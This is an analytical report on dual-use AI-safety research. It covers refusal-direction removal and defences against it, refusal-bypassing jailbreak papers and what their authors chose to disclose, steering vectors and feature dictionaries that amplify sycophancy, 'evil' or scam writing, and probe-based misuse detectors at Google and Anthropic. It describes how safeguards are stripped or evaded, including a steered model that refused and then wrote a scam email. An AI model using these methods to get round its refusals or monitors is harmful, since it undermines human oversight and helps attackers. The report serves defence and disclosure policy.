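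Attackers use open AI systems. According to Axios, researchers at the firm Dream reported in August an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. But this doesn't show that the attackers needed a model without refusals.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues, based on early tests of other open models, that the alarm may exceed the threat. In July the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model, on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, while the most capable proprietary models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. This was a fair reason for calm in July, but it no longer held for the best open model by the end of September, because GLM-5.3 had produced dozens of complete exploits on the same benchmark.

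Defenders also use these models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in of its systems after safeguards stopped American models from helping. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 rated critical or high-severity. These examples support the case for open models that refuse less, but they don't show that defenders need a model with its refusals removed.

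*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) tested whether removing the refusal direction from small open-weight models helps with legitimate security work. The 60 test prompts included 30 authorised defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and ten requests for misuse. Removing the direction raised the average score on the defensive tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50 out of 1, while compliance with the misuse requests rose from 10% to 47%. Training the models on similar defensive tasks produced a much higher score of 0.87, with misuse compliance of 13%.

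These models had at most 3 billion parameters, and ten misuse requests is a small sample. A more capable model might have more skills that its refusals keep people from using. Still, the result fits how the edit works. The edit removes refusals without adding knowledge, so a model that can't repair the code still can't afterward. Attackers likewise gain only what the model could already do.

### Training models to resist the edit

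Developers can respond to the refusal paper by trying to spread refusal across more of the model, so that no single edit removes it. One attempt is extended-refusal training, which teaches the model to give longer refusals with an explanation instead of a short stock phrase. Isaac and Gervais cite work showing that this training makes a model more resistant to the removal of a single direction.

Another approach, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from 2025, repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the model so that it would still refuse afterward. SEAM, also from 2025, ties harmful and ordinary abilities together during training, so that anyone who fine-tunes the model for harm also damages its general competence.

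Both defences guard against fine-tuning, and earlier research had already got past them with small changes to the fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needed to fine-tune at all. They applied the defences to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removed refusal directions and tested the results on three collections of harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that each model fulfilled before and after abliteration:

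| Protection | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM added | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR added | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM offered little protection because its trap works only if the attacker fine-tunes the model, and abliteration involves no training. TAR did much better on BeaverTails, but its HarmBench result of 33% is doubtful, because Kuo and colleagues give 77% elsewhere in the paper for what they describe as the same search. Their AdvBench figure also changes, from 62% to 68%. Both defences also tended to make the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

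The attack figures overstate how well a single altered model works, because the researchers tried 96 variants of the edit on each model and counted a request as fulfilled if any variant succeeded. Someone who downloads an altered model gets only one variant. When the researchers picked a single variant in advance, the SEAM model fulfilled 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench requests, but only 8% of the HarmBench requests. With five variants to choose from, the HarmBench figure was 90%. A defence like this might inconvenience people who rely on other people's uploads, but it wouldn't slow an attacker who can make several copies and try each.

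Kuo and colleagues then built a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning, which simulates the removal of refusal during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Developers can add it to existing defences. It reduced the success of abliteration, of writing the start of the model's answer, and of the two together by 10% to 20%. This is a real improvement, and nobody could have designed the defence without knowing how the attack works. But when success rates start as high as SEAM's, an attacker can still usually get the model to comply.

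All of these methods protect a refusal but leave the knowledge behind it in place, which Kuo and colleagues see as the underlying weakness. Developers could instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, since abliteration can't restore a fact that the model never learned. An attacker would need to have the missing knowledge already and supply it by fine-tuning the model or putting it in the prompt. Filtering works much better for a subject like biological weapons, where a developer can pick out a fairly narrow body of dangerous text, than for hacking. GLM-5.3 learned to write exploits partly by practising on tasks meant to teach it to find flaws, and removing everything useful to an attacker would also remove what defenders need.

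So far, the paper has helped testers more than people building defences. An evaluator can remove a model's refusals to find out whether it knows the answers to questions it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic got its 100% figure for GLM-5.3 by using abliteration to test the safeguards. Kuo and colleagues used the same method to show that two recent defences protect less than their designers' tests suggested. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights can now easily check what the model will do without its refusals, so they have little excuse for relying on them.

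### What the authors think now

In his retrospective, Nanda asked whether publishing the finding had been good on balance. He had underestimated the demand for open models without refusals, but he thought they would have been available anyway and that the paper hadn't made much difference. He had hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards were, and he thought it probably had, but he didn't know whether anyone had acted differently as a result. He thought the largest effect was on research, where the paper had more than 400 citations and had become a favourite short demonstration that interpretability finds something real.

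Nanda is probably right that such models would exist without the paper, since fine-tuning could already produce them. But his argument is more about whether attackers could get any model without refusals than about how many models people would have altered, how soon after each release, and how good the copies would be. If altering a model still took a weekend, fewer people would do it for each new release, and good altered copies of some models might take weeks to appear, rather than the days it took for GLM-5.3. The paper very likely increased availability in that sense, and the popularity of the method suggests that it also increased use. Neither Nanda's account nor the tests of GLM-5.3 identifies any resulting harm.

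Arditi was less settled. "I honestly feel a bit torn", he told Stokel-Walker in November 2026.

Some of the people who make the tools see little to regret. The developer of one calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". A commenter under the 2024 post had similarly argued that a model should do what its user asks, and that refusals mostly enforce a company's policy against the user. Nanda partly agreed. He thought a lot of corporate censorship was dumb and didn't care whether GPT-4 said naughty words, but he wanted refusals to hold once models could help people do serious harm.

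The objection has some merit for the many refusals that only spare a company embarrassment, and for security workers whose honest requests resemble an attack. It is much weaker for a model that can write working browser exploits. The edit also doesn't distinguish between these cases. In Isaac and Gervais's test, it slightly improved the models' defensive work but made them more than four times as likely to comply with a request for misuse.

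The stakes are higher now than in April 2024 because the method has since worked on a model that can build browser exploits. Arditi and colleagues could not withdraw the method when that happened.

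## Later refusal studies and what their authors chose to release

Researchers who studied refusal in 2026 could see how widely people had adopted the 2024 method. Four papers from that year build on the refusal direction, and each is useful to both defenders and attackers. Their authors made different choices about what to release. Three of the papers explain the choice, though some of the explanations fit poorly with the results in the same paper.

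### What the papers offer defenders and attackers

Cahyono (2026), in *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement*, tested whether safety training, most of which is in English, also covers harmful requests that mix in other languages. Six open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave no harmful answers to requests in English, but the mixed-language attack got harmful answers to most of the same requests. A developer who tests only in English would miss the problem. The July paper recommends training refusal in more languages and spreading it over several layers and directions.

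Cahyono also proposes measuring, before a model's release, how much its refusal depends on a single layer. The paper reports this measurement for only two models, both heavily dependent on one layer, so the results aren't yet evidence that spreading refusal across layers would help. The paper also gives attackers a more targeted way to disguise a request. Cahyono concludes from this that any finding that locates a specific safety mechanism is in principle "a blueprint for disabling it".

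In May, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) reported in *Refusal Before Decoding* that probes can predict whether a model will refuse before it writes a word. In each of the three open-weight models tested, the best probes in the first half of the layers were right more than 99% of the time. A developer could use such a probe to catch harmful requests early and with little compute. The researchers left that to future work and used the probes to speed up an automated search for jailbreaks, which attackers could also do.

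Most language models are transformers, which draw on earlier words through a mechanism called attention. State-space models carry forward a running summary instead. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, from September, tests whether refusal has the same internal form in both. The researchers translated a Llama model's refusal direction into the activation space of Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model. Removing the translated direction raised Falcon-Mamba's share of harmful answers from 10.5% to 44.0%. When they removed a random direction instead, the share was 9.0%.

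Defenders can use the same translation to adapt a detector from one model to another. With 64 labelled examples from the new model and a 5% false-alarm rate, a translated detector caught 74.2% of harmful prompts of a kind missing from those examples, compared with 62.8% for a detector built from the examples alone. Attackers also learn where to find refusal in model designs that existing removal tools don't cover.

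The fourth paper, *BioRefusalAudit*, describes a tool for measuring refusal depth that one independent researcher built over a weekend in April. The tool labels each answer, for example as a refusal or a hedge, and estimates which kinds of sparse-autoencoder features should be active when an answer of that type is genuine. It then compares this estimate with the features that are actually active. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the two patterns, so a score near zero means they match closely.

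Its ordinary tests also produced useful warnings. One model refused either 65 of 75 prompts or none, depending only on how the text was formatted. Attackers could use the score as feedback on their phrasing.

### Measured and asserted uplift

Cahyono measured uplift directly by running two earlier attacks on the same models. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful requests, the new attack succeeded 1.0 to 1.7 times as often as the better earlier attack, depending on the model. Both succeeded 92% of the time on Mistral-7B, but the new attack raised success on a small DeepSeek model from 47% to 80%. The new attack's prompts, written for the open models, also worked 35.5% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, an older hosted model from OpenAI, compared with 29.3% for the better earlier attack.

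It is less clear how much of this comes from knowing the refusal direction. The attack includes a preparatory step that doesn't use the direction. Without that step, it did worse in 14 of 18 combinations of model and test than the simpler of the two earlier attacks, which doesn't use the model's internals. Cahyono doesn't mention giving the simpler attack the same preparation, which would have been a fairer comparison. Knowing the refusal direction may help attackers less than the paper's discussion suggests.

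Collu and colleagues also measured uplift, but their headline figure overstates it. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the probe cut the time for one search step by up to 72%, though searching is only part of an attack. A whole attack with that probe took 754 seconds on average, compared with 868 for the original method, and the times varied so much that the researchers don't claim a real difference. The attack also succeeded less often, 82% of the time compared with 89%. On the smallest model, attacks took longer on average with every probe the researchers tried.

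In another test, the researchers reversed the search so that it favoured prompts the probe predicted the model would refuse. This should have ruined the attack if the probe had been guiding it, but the success rate on the two smaller models stayed at about 90% or higher. The search seems to have worked on those models more or less regardless of the probe's output.

The more worrying result is that probe guidance can make prompts carry over better from one model to another. Prompts that the original method developed on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on the 27-billion-parameter one 15% of the time. Seven of the eight probe-guided versions did better, and the best reached 38%. Only two of eight did better when the researchers developed the prompts on a small Llama model. The ethics statement in *Refusal Before Decoding* discusses faster attacks but not better transfer between models,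 which would matter more to someone attacking a hosted model.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* estimates its uplift to attackers by reasoning rather than measurement. Its ethics statement first presents the translation between models as a new risk. But anyone who holds an open-weight model can compute that model's own refusal direction. On Falcon-Mamba, the model's own direction worked about as well as the translated one (41.5% compared with 44.0%), and on a second state-space model it worked better (42.0% compared with 25.5%). The translation therefore adds little for an attacker who has the model's weights.

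The remaining uplift is knowing where in these models to look. The authors concede in their statement that this makes the search faster for people who already strip safety training from open models, but they don't estimate how much time it would save, which was the figure they most needed for their decision. Publishing the location gave attackers little if a hobbyist would have found it in an afternoon, but it could let them alter a whole class of models if nobody had managed to do so before.

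The risk that *BioRefusalAudit* describes is plausible but untested, since nobody tried to use the score to improve an attack. The results suggest that the score would be a poor guide for now. Its ranking of the hazardous and harmless groups reversed after the researcher recalibrated it on prompts with a different framing, so it could easily mislead both attackers and defenders.

### What the authors held back

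The abstract of Cahyono's paper links to the attack code. The paper contains the clearest warning of the four about dual use, but no ethics statement and no account of how that warning affected the release.

Collu and colleagues released their code and data but withheld the harmful answers that their jailbreaks produced. Withholding the answers is worthwhile because it keeps dangerous text out of circulation, but it does little to limit the attack, since anyone who runs the code on an open-weight model will get new jailbreaks and new answers. They also wrote that they had avoided unnecessary operational detail that would make misuse much easier, but it is hard to see what that can mean when the working code is public.

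The September paper likewise reports harmful answers only as percentages, and its researchers released no jailbreak material. They promised to publish their code, data and results with the paper. Again, the part they withheld is the easiest to rebuild, because the jailbreaks they tested were already public and the models are free to download.

They did handle one difficult disclosure well by reporting that a widely known jailbreak completely evaded their detector on one of the models. Attackers already had the jailbreak, while a defender who adopted the detector without knowing about the gap would have trusted it too much.

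*BioRefusalAudit* has the most elaborate controls. The code, the trained autoencoders and the 53 harmless and dual-use prompts are public, but access to the 22 most sensitive prompts requires a signed attestation. The whole project carries the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights and allows civil action against people who break it. The researcher chose this licence because common ones such as MIT and Apache place no such duties on users.

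These controls don't match the risk the paper describes. The attacker in question wants feedback on phrasing, which the public scoring tool provides. The attestation protects only the prompts, which the researcher wrote so that a lecturer could say them in a university biology class. An attacker would bring their own prompts. A public demonstration, *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer* (2026), also covers results for all 75 prompts, so the attestation restricts at most the wording of the 22 sensitive ones.

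The licence covers the tool, but it can only deter people who can be identified and sued. It might deter a company like the start-up that sells access to an altered GLM-5.3, but it wouldn't deter an anonymous attacker. Withholding the tool might not have delayed a skilled attacker for long either, since its creator needed only a weekend, a cheap graphics card and some rented computing power.

### Whether anyone told the developers

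None of the four papers reports that its authors warned a developer. The omission matters most for Cahyono, who tested a hosted model that OpenAI could still have fixed. Collu and colleagues attacked only open-weight models. In the September paper's ethics statement, the authors claim to follow responsible-disclosure norms but don't name a developer they contacted.

*BioRefusalAudit* at least gives a reason for not notifying developers. The researcher considered the formatting and answer-length problems observable through ordinary testing and therefore not new vulnerabilities. But developers may not have noticed a weakness that ordinary testing could reveal, and the researcher also complains that no standard check for formatting problems exists before deployment. Emailing the developers would have taken little effort. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of hosted models, also states openly that its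 author told no vendor because the jailbreaks used familiar strategies, though the author shares the exact prompts only on request.

This silence is common in related research. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Nine of the papers described getting around a model's safeguards, and none of the nine reported this to the model's provider. More than half of the 54 recognised that their work could be misused, but only 15% described a concrete measure against misuse, while 91% explained how they had protected their own experiment, such as by running the agent in an isolated environment.

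### Reasons that could have changed the decision

A reason for publishing is persuasive if different facts would have favored withholding the work. "We found no new vulnerability" passes this test because the author might have found one. An author could write "Openness helps defenders" about almost any weakness, so it fails. The table applies this test to the main reasons in the four papers.

| Paper | Reason for its release | Could it have led to a different decision? |
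|---|---|---|
| Cahyono | None given | No |
| Collu and colleagues | Openness about weaknesses leads to stronger defences | No, this applies to any weakness |
| Collu and colleagues | The method mainly speeds up existing attacks | Yes, if the improvement had been large, but they set no limit |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | A defence for unusual designs is worth the added risk | Yes, if the defence had added little |
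| *BioRefusalAudit* | The tests found no unknown vulnerability | Yes, a new one would have called for telling the developer first |

The September paper gives the most serious reason for publishing, but its own results weaken that reason. Publication helps attackers against models for which they lack established tools, which by itself is an argument for holding back. The authors published anyway because they considered a working defence for those models their main contribution. But the body of the paper describes the steering method as a test of where refusal can be read, "not a defense contribution". On Falcon-Mamba, steering cut the success rate of one common kind of jailbreak from 98% to 5%, but sending a fixed refusal message whenever the same detector fired protected the model equally well.

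Defenders therefore needed the detector but not the steering direction. The authors could have published the detector with the fixed message and only outlined the removal experiments. That would have weakened their scientific case, because removing the direction was their best evidence that different designs share it. A capable attacker might also have worked out the rest from the detector. They may still have been right to publish everything, but the benefit that justified doing so was mostly scientific, while their ethics statement attributes that benefit to the defence.

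*BioRefusalAudit* is the only one of the four studies that gives a rule for later work. If someone uses the tool to find a feature that disables refusal when suppressed, for example, the paper recommends telling the model's developer before publishing. This is more useful than a general promise to be responsible, because readers can check whether later authors followed the rule.

Computer-security conferences have begun to ask for this kind of reasoning. Under its 2026 rules, USENIX Security expects authors to weigh the possible harms and state why they decided to proceed. Happe and Cito found both an explicit weighing of harms and a stated decision in only four of the 54 papers they reviewed, though most of the papers predate those rules.

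## Steering vectors and feature dictionaries: released, filtered or kept private

Researchers have found steering vectors that turn traits such as flattery and malice up or down inside a model, as they can with refusal. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain millions of features, each of which can serve as a steering vector. Publishing a dictionary can therefore release millions of vectors at once, possibly including one for scam emails. Google DeepMind has released its dictionaries openly. The start-up Goodfire removed harmful features before releasing its dictionaries, while Anthropic and OpenAI have described features of their hosted models without releasing the dictionaries.

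### The same vector with the opposite sign

Whoever runs the model chooses the strength $\alpha$ at which to add a steering vector $v$ to the activations $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If $v$ points from honest answers towards flattering ones, a negative $\alpha$ reduces flattery and a positive one increases it.

A feature dictionary may be slightly better for causing bad behaviour than for stopping it. In September 2024, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reported that strengthening a behaviour usually took only one feature, while preventing one often meant turning down several. Dictionaries often contain near-duplicate features, and when one feature is turned down, another may compensate for it.

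*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify. Formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel, were much harder. Ten examples were enough to find a usable steering direction.

### Anthropic's persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find vectors for character traits. Given a trait and a description of it, the program writes prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, then compares the model's activations during the two kinds of answer. The researchers focused on "evil", sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination.

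The researchers tested each vector by adding it to the model. The evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. As with the refusal direction, the test confirmed the finding but also demonstrated how to misuse it.

The researchers monitored each trait by measuring how far the model's activations extended along its vector. They tested this with system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. The evil vector tended to be active just before the model gave an evil answer, so a monitor could flag the answer before it appeared.

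The researchers also tried to limit the traits a model picks up in training. They built datasets that caused bad behaviour. One of these, a set of maths problems with wrong answers, surprisingly made models evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Subtracting a trait's vector after training reversed the change but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better. The bad data normally pushes the model towards the trait, but if the vector already supplies that push, training changes the model less. These models kept their good behaviour and lost little or nothing on a test of general knowledge. Because this defence adds the evil vector, as an attacker would, Anthropic could hardly have explained it without revealing the harmful use.

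Developers can also use the vectors to screen training data. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the researchers found samples likely to strengthen a trait, including some that another AI model had failed to flag. Models trained on the samples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector became more sycophantic. An attacker could use the same method to collect such samples and submit them to a host that lets customers fine-tune its models. The host might accept them if it screens only for openly harmful text. Anthropic's announcement doesn't discuss this or any other misuse.

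Anthropic published the method and reported results for two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping the vectors secret would have protected little, since anyone who can run these models can recompute them. The vectors probably also give little help to someone who simply wants malicious answers, because the system prompts in the monitoring test got evil answers from the models without access to their activations. The data screening looks more useful to an attacker, since it can find harmful training examples that other filters miss.

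### Harmless features that weaken refusals

A steering vector can also change behaviour unrelated to its label. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) measured how steering affects refusals when the vector isn't designed to change them. They tested open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models fulfilled none of the requests.

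The researchers steered the models in random directions and, for Llama 3.1 8B, along features from a dictionary that Goodfire had trained. Another model judged the answers and counted nonsense as safe.

Random steering raised compliance from zero to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. In the largest test, the researchers tried 1,000 random directions at strengths that did little damage to the models' general knowledge. On average, Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled 4.6% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 7B fulfilled 3.8%. A thousand features from Goodfire's dictionary also averaged 4.6% on the Llama model, though the researchers applied them at a different layer. In a smaller test that used only one request and applied both at the same layer and strength, the features raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random directions did.

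Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model fulfil at least one harmful request. Korznikov and colleagues write that 353 worked on five or more, although a caption in the same paper gives the number as 668. The most effective feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests. The labels did not indicate this risk, and the most effective features included "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". Another feature made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it would normally refuse.

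A provider can't easily screen for these features. One that makes a model comply with a request about fraud may have no effect on a request about weapons, so a short safety test will miss many of them. Comparing them with the refusal direction doesn't help much, because the harmful features in the study had almost no overlap with it. A thorough check would have to try every feature on a wide range of requests. In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary with roughly 12 million active features, and testing each one on even 100 requests would produce more than a billion answers to judge.

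An attacker who holds the weights gains little from a random vector that works about one time in twenty, because removing the refusal direction works much better. Random vectors matter more for services that let customers steer a hosted model. Korznikov and colleagues found that an attacker could combine random vectors into a much stronger one just by steering the model and reading its answers. The combined vector raised compliance about fourfold on average, and from 5.7% to 63.4% on one Falcon model.

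*The Rogue Scalpel* also tests the "brand identity" feature on Goodfire's public steering service, at its default settings. When asked for a scam email, the model refused and then wrote one. The paper's impact statement presents publication as a warning to the field but doesn't mention telling Goodfire, which could have changed the service.

Other researchers found similar side effects with vectors that a business might use. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model more compliant or to format its answers as structured data. Although built from harmless examples, these vectors weakened refusals and made jailbreaks substantially more successful. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models. One Qwen model fulfilled 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards "self-awareness". Adding simple jailbreaks raised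 this to 80%.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) isolates the part of a steering vector that damages safety, so that a provider can remove it and keep the rest. The harmful parts of vectors for three behaviours overlapped, which suggests that they weaken refusal in related ways. If the method holds up, a provider could repair vectors instead of guessing which ones are dangerous. But the removed part is a direction that weakens refusal, so publishing it would raise the same disclosure problem.

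### Three ways to handle a scam-email feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized hosted model. One feature responded to scam emails. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone for money, but when the researchers turned this feature up far enough, it wrote one asking for $1,000,000. Turning up other features made it write insecure code or hateful text.

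Anthropic published the features' labels, examples of text that activated them and the results of steering, but kept the dictionaries private. Templeton and colleagues write that the model is proprietary for "both safety and competitive reasons", and that they left out details such as its size for the same reasons. They don't separate the two motives or give a specific reason for withholding the dictionaries. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic added that its users can't manipulate features as the researchers did.

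OpenAI made a similar choice a few weeks later. Its *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. OpenAI released its code, a viewer for some of the features and a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a much older and weaker model. It did not list the GPT-4 dictionary among the releases or explain why.

Google DeepMind released dictionaries for Gemma 2, its open-weight model family, in July 2024. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, argued that the cost of training dictionaries was holding back research outside industry, and that earlier work on proprietary models was hard for others to build on. Their main release had more than 400 autoencoders and 30 million features. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The licence lets others reuse and adapt the dictionaries,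 even commercially, as long as they give credit.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended this to every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, and added tools for studying refusals and jailbreaks in the chat versions. The announcement uses a feature for online scams to show how researchers can see a model recognising a fraudulent email. Anyone who downloads the model and the dictionary can try turning that feature up. The company hopes outside researchers will use the tools to develop defences, but the announcement doesn't mention misuse or filtering.

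Goodfire said it had filtered out many of the most obviously harmful features before its first public preview in September 2024. It also screened what users typed and what the model answered. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists features for dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour among those removed from Ember, the company's later steering product. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features.

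*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, which never activate, so they don't show how many harmful features Goodfire found. The company said most of the harm at this scale involved graphic descriptions of crime, which the features had picked up from the chat data used to train the dictionaries. It didn't think releasing dictionaries for current open models would meaningfully increase the risk from biological weapons or persuasion, because the models weren't capable enough. That reason could stop applying as models become more capable, and Goodfire promised to develop safety evaluations as it moved to larger models.

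In January 2025 Goodfire made both dictionaries free to download, saying in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* that it wanted to speed up interpretability research. It removed "toxic features" from the larger one before release, according to that dictionary's download page. By February 2026 Goodfire had marked its original demo and API as deprecated.

### The price of a filter

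Korznikov and colleagues tested features from the smaller dictionary, from which Goodfire had removed about 30%. They were therefore very probably using an already filtered dictionary, yet 817 of their 1,000 features still got past a refusal. The scam email from Goodfire's service also seems to have passed the company's separate check on answers.

The filter could still stop a customer from looking up a fraud feature and amplifying it. That gives some protection in a hosted product, where customers may have no other way to reach the activations. It gives much less if the model can be downloaded, because someone with Llama's weights can compute a fraud vector from a few examples, much as Anthropic's program does for character traits, or remove the refusal direction and ask for the scam email directly.

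The filter hinders outside researchers more than attackers. It removes the features researchers would most want for studying how a model represents dangerous requests, or for building a monitor to catch them. An application process reduces this problem, but McGrath says only that the company evaluates requests carefully, without giving criteria. A researcher who is refused can try to train a replacement dictionary, but that takes far more computing power than finding a single steering vector, which is usually all an attacker needs.

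Keeping a dictionary private makes more sense for a hosted model, although it adds little protection, because an outsider couldn't use Anthropic's dictionary to steer Claude without access to Claude's activations. The dictionary would become much more useful to an attacker if someone stole the weights, and even without a theft, publishing it might reveal commercially valuable details about the model. While the dictionary is private, outside researchers can't check whether the labels are right or whether the published examples are typical. They would need access to the activations as well as the dictionary to do so.

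The case for releasing a feature dictionary openly is strongest when the model's weights are already public and the dictionary is expensive to make, as with Gemma. Release makes an attacker's work somewhat easier, but it also gives university groups a tool they probably couldn't afford to build. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the DeepMind team had given lower priority to basic research on such tools, so outside work may also matter more now.

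Korznikov and colleagues could test Goodfire's filter because the company had published the feature dictionary and let the public use its service. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on Claude's features.

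## Detectors in deployed models: publishing the method and keeping the detector

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a paper on using probes to catch misuse of a hosted chatbot. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both papers explain the method in enough detail for another developer to copy it, but neither announces a release of the trained detector.

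### From activations to a refusal

A chatbot already computes activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a probe can read them with almost no extra computation. The probe gives each token a score, positive if the token suggests harm and negative if it doesn't, and combines the scores into one for the whole prompt.

Combining them is difficult when the prompt is long. Suppose that ten tokens in a prompt of 1,000 ask for an attack and score 5, while the other 990 are ordinary code and score −1. The average is

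$$\frac{10 \times 5 + 990 \times (-1)}{1000} = -0.94$$

so a probe that averages all the scores lets the prompt through. A probe that takes the single highest score would catch it, but a long harmless prompt is also likely to contain a few tokens that score high by chance. Google's preferred probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which in this example is 5. In tests with very long prompts, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks and the preferred probe missed 3%. One design based on the highest single scores flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

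The developer then has to choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on legitimate security questions a weight of 2. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and nearly all users are harmless.

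A score above the threshold doesn't have to lead to a refusal. In one of Google's designs, low scores pass, high scores count as attacks, and a language model reads the prompts in between. Anthropic's probe scores the conversation while Claude is writing. If the score gets too high, a separate classifier, built from a smaller Claude model, reads the text, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

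If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined score is −0.7, which is below a threshold of 0, so Claude would keep writing. A false alarm from the probe then uses only a little computing. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, about one in 110 of the conversations the classifier read.

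### What the detectors caught and what they cost

Kramár and colleagues compared their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to judge the same requests:

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged an ordinary request | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged a harmless security question | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed a short attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed an attack spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
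| Missed a known jailbreak | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed a newly disguised attack | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Combining the two gave a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Google used the findings in building the probes it now runs in Gemini, but the error rates of those probes may differ from the ones in the table. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

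*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's older system a year earlier. That system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased the amount of computing needed by 23%. The new system needs about 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's later implementation of the old design, mostly because it runs the separate classifier on so few conversations.

To test the system, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $35,000 for jailbreaks reported privately. They spent about 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found one such attack, which took 30 hours, and no attack answered all eight questions.

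This is strong evidence, but it doesn't rule out a better attack. On an earlier version, participants in the bounty programme also failed to find an attack that answered all eight questions in comparable detail, but experts outside the programme then found some with a lot of effort and automated tools. The participants used the same kind of interface as a customer and couldn't inspect the probe, so the results show how well the system works while the detector is secret. It might do much worse if the weights leaked.

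### What the companies published

Both papers give the equations for the probes and explain how to train them. Google's also includes training settings, the number of examples of each kind, and pseudocode for two designs found by an AI system. The researchers repeated some of the work on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, with existing datasets on subjects such as ethics and news. Outsiders can use that model and those datasets to check that the designs work in general, but not to measure how often they catch attacks on Gemini.

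Anthropic's paper describes two kinds of attack that got past the company's previous detectors. It also presents the replacement system, including how it weights its two scores. Besides the trained probes, both companies seem to have withheld the main training data and the exact thresholds in use.

A probe for Claude, like Anthropic's private feature dictionaries, would be of little use to other developers, who don't have Claude's activations and can train their own probes using the published method. But keeping the probe private stops the public from auditing it. An outside researcher can send Claude harmless questions and count the refusals, but can't easily tell whether the probe, the classifier or Claude's own training caused them.

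Cunningham and colleagues also found that software bugs around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks. Finding such a bug requires testing the whole service, because neither a description of the method nor the trained probe would reveal it.

### Detectors that anyone can download

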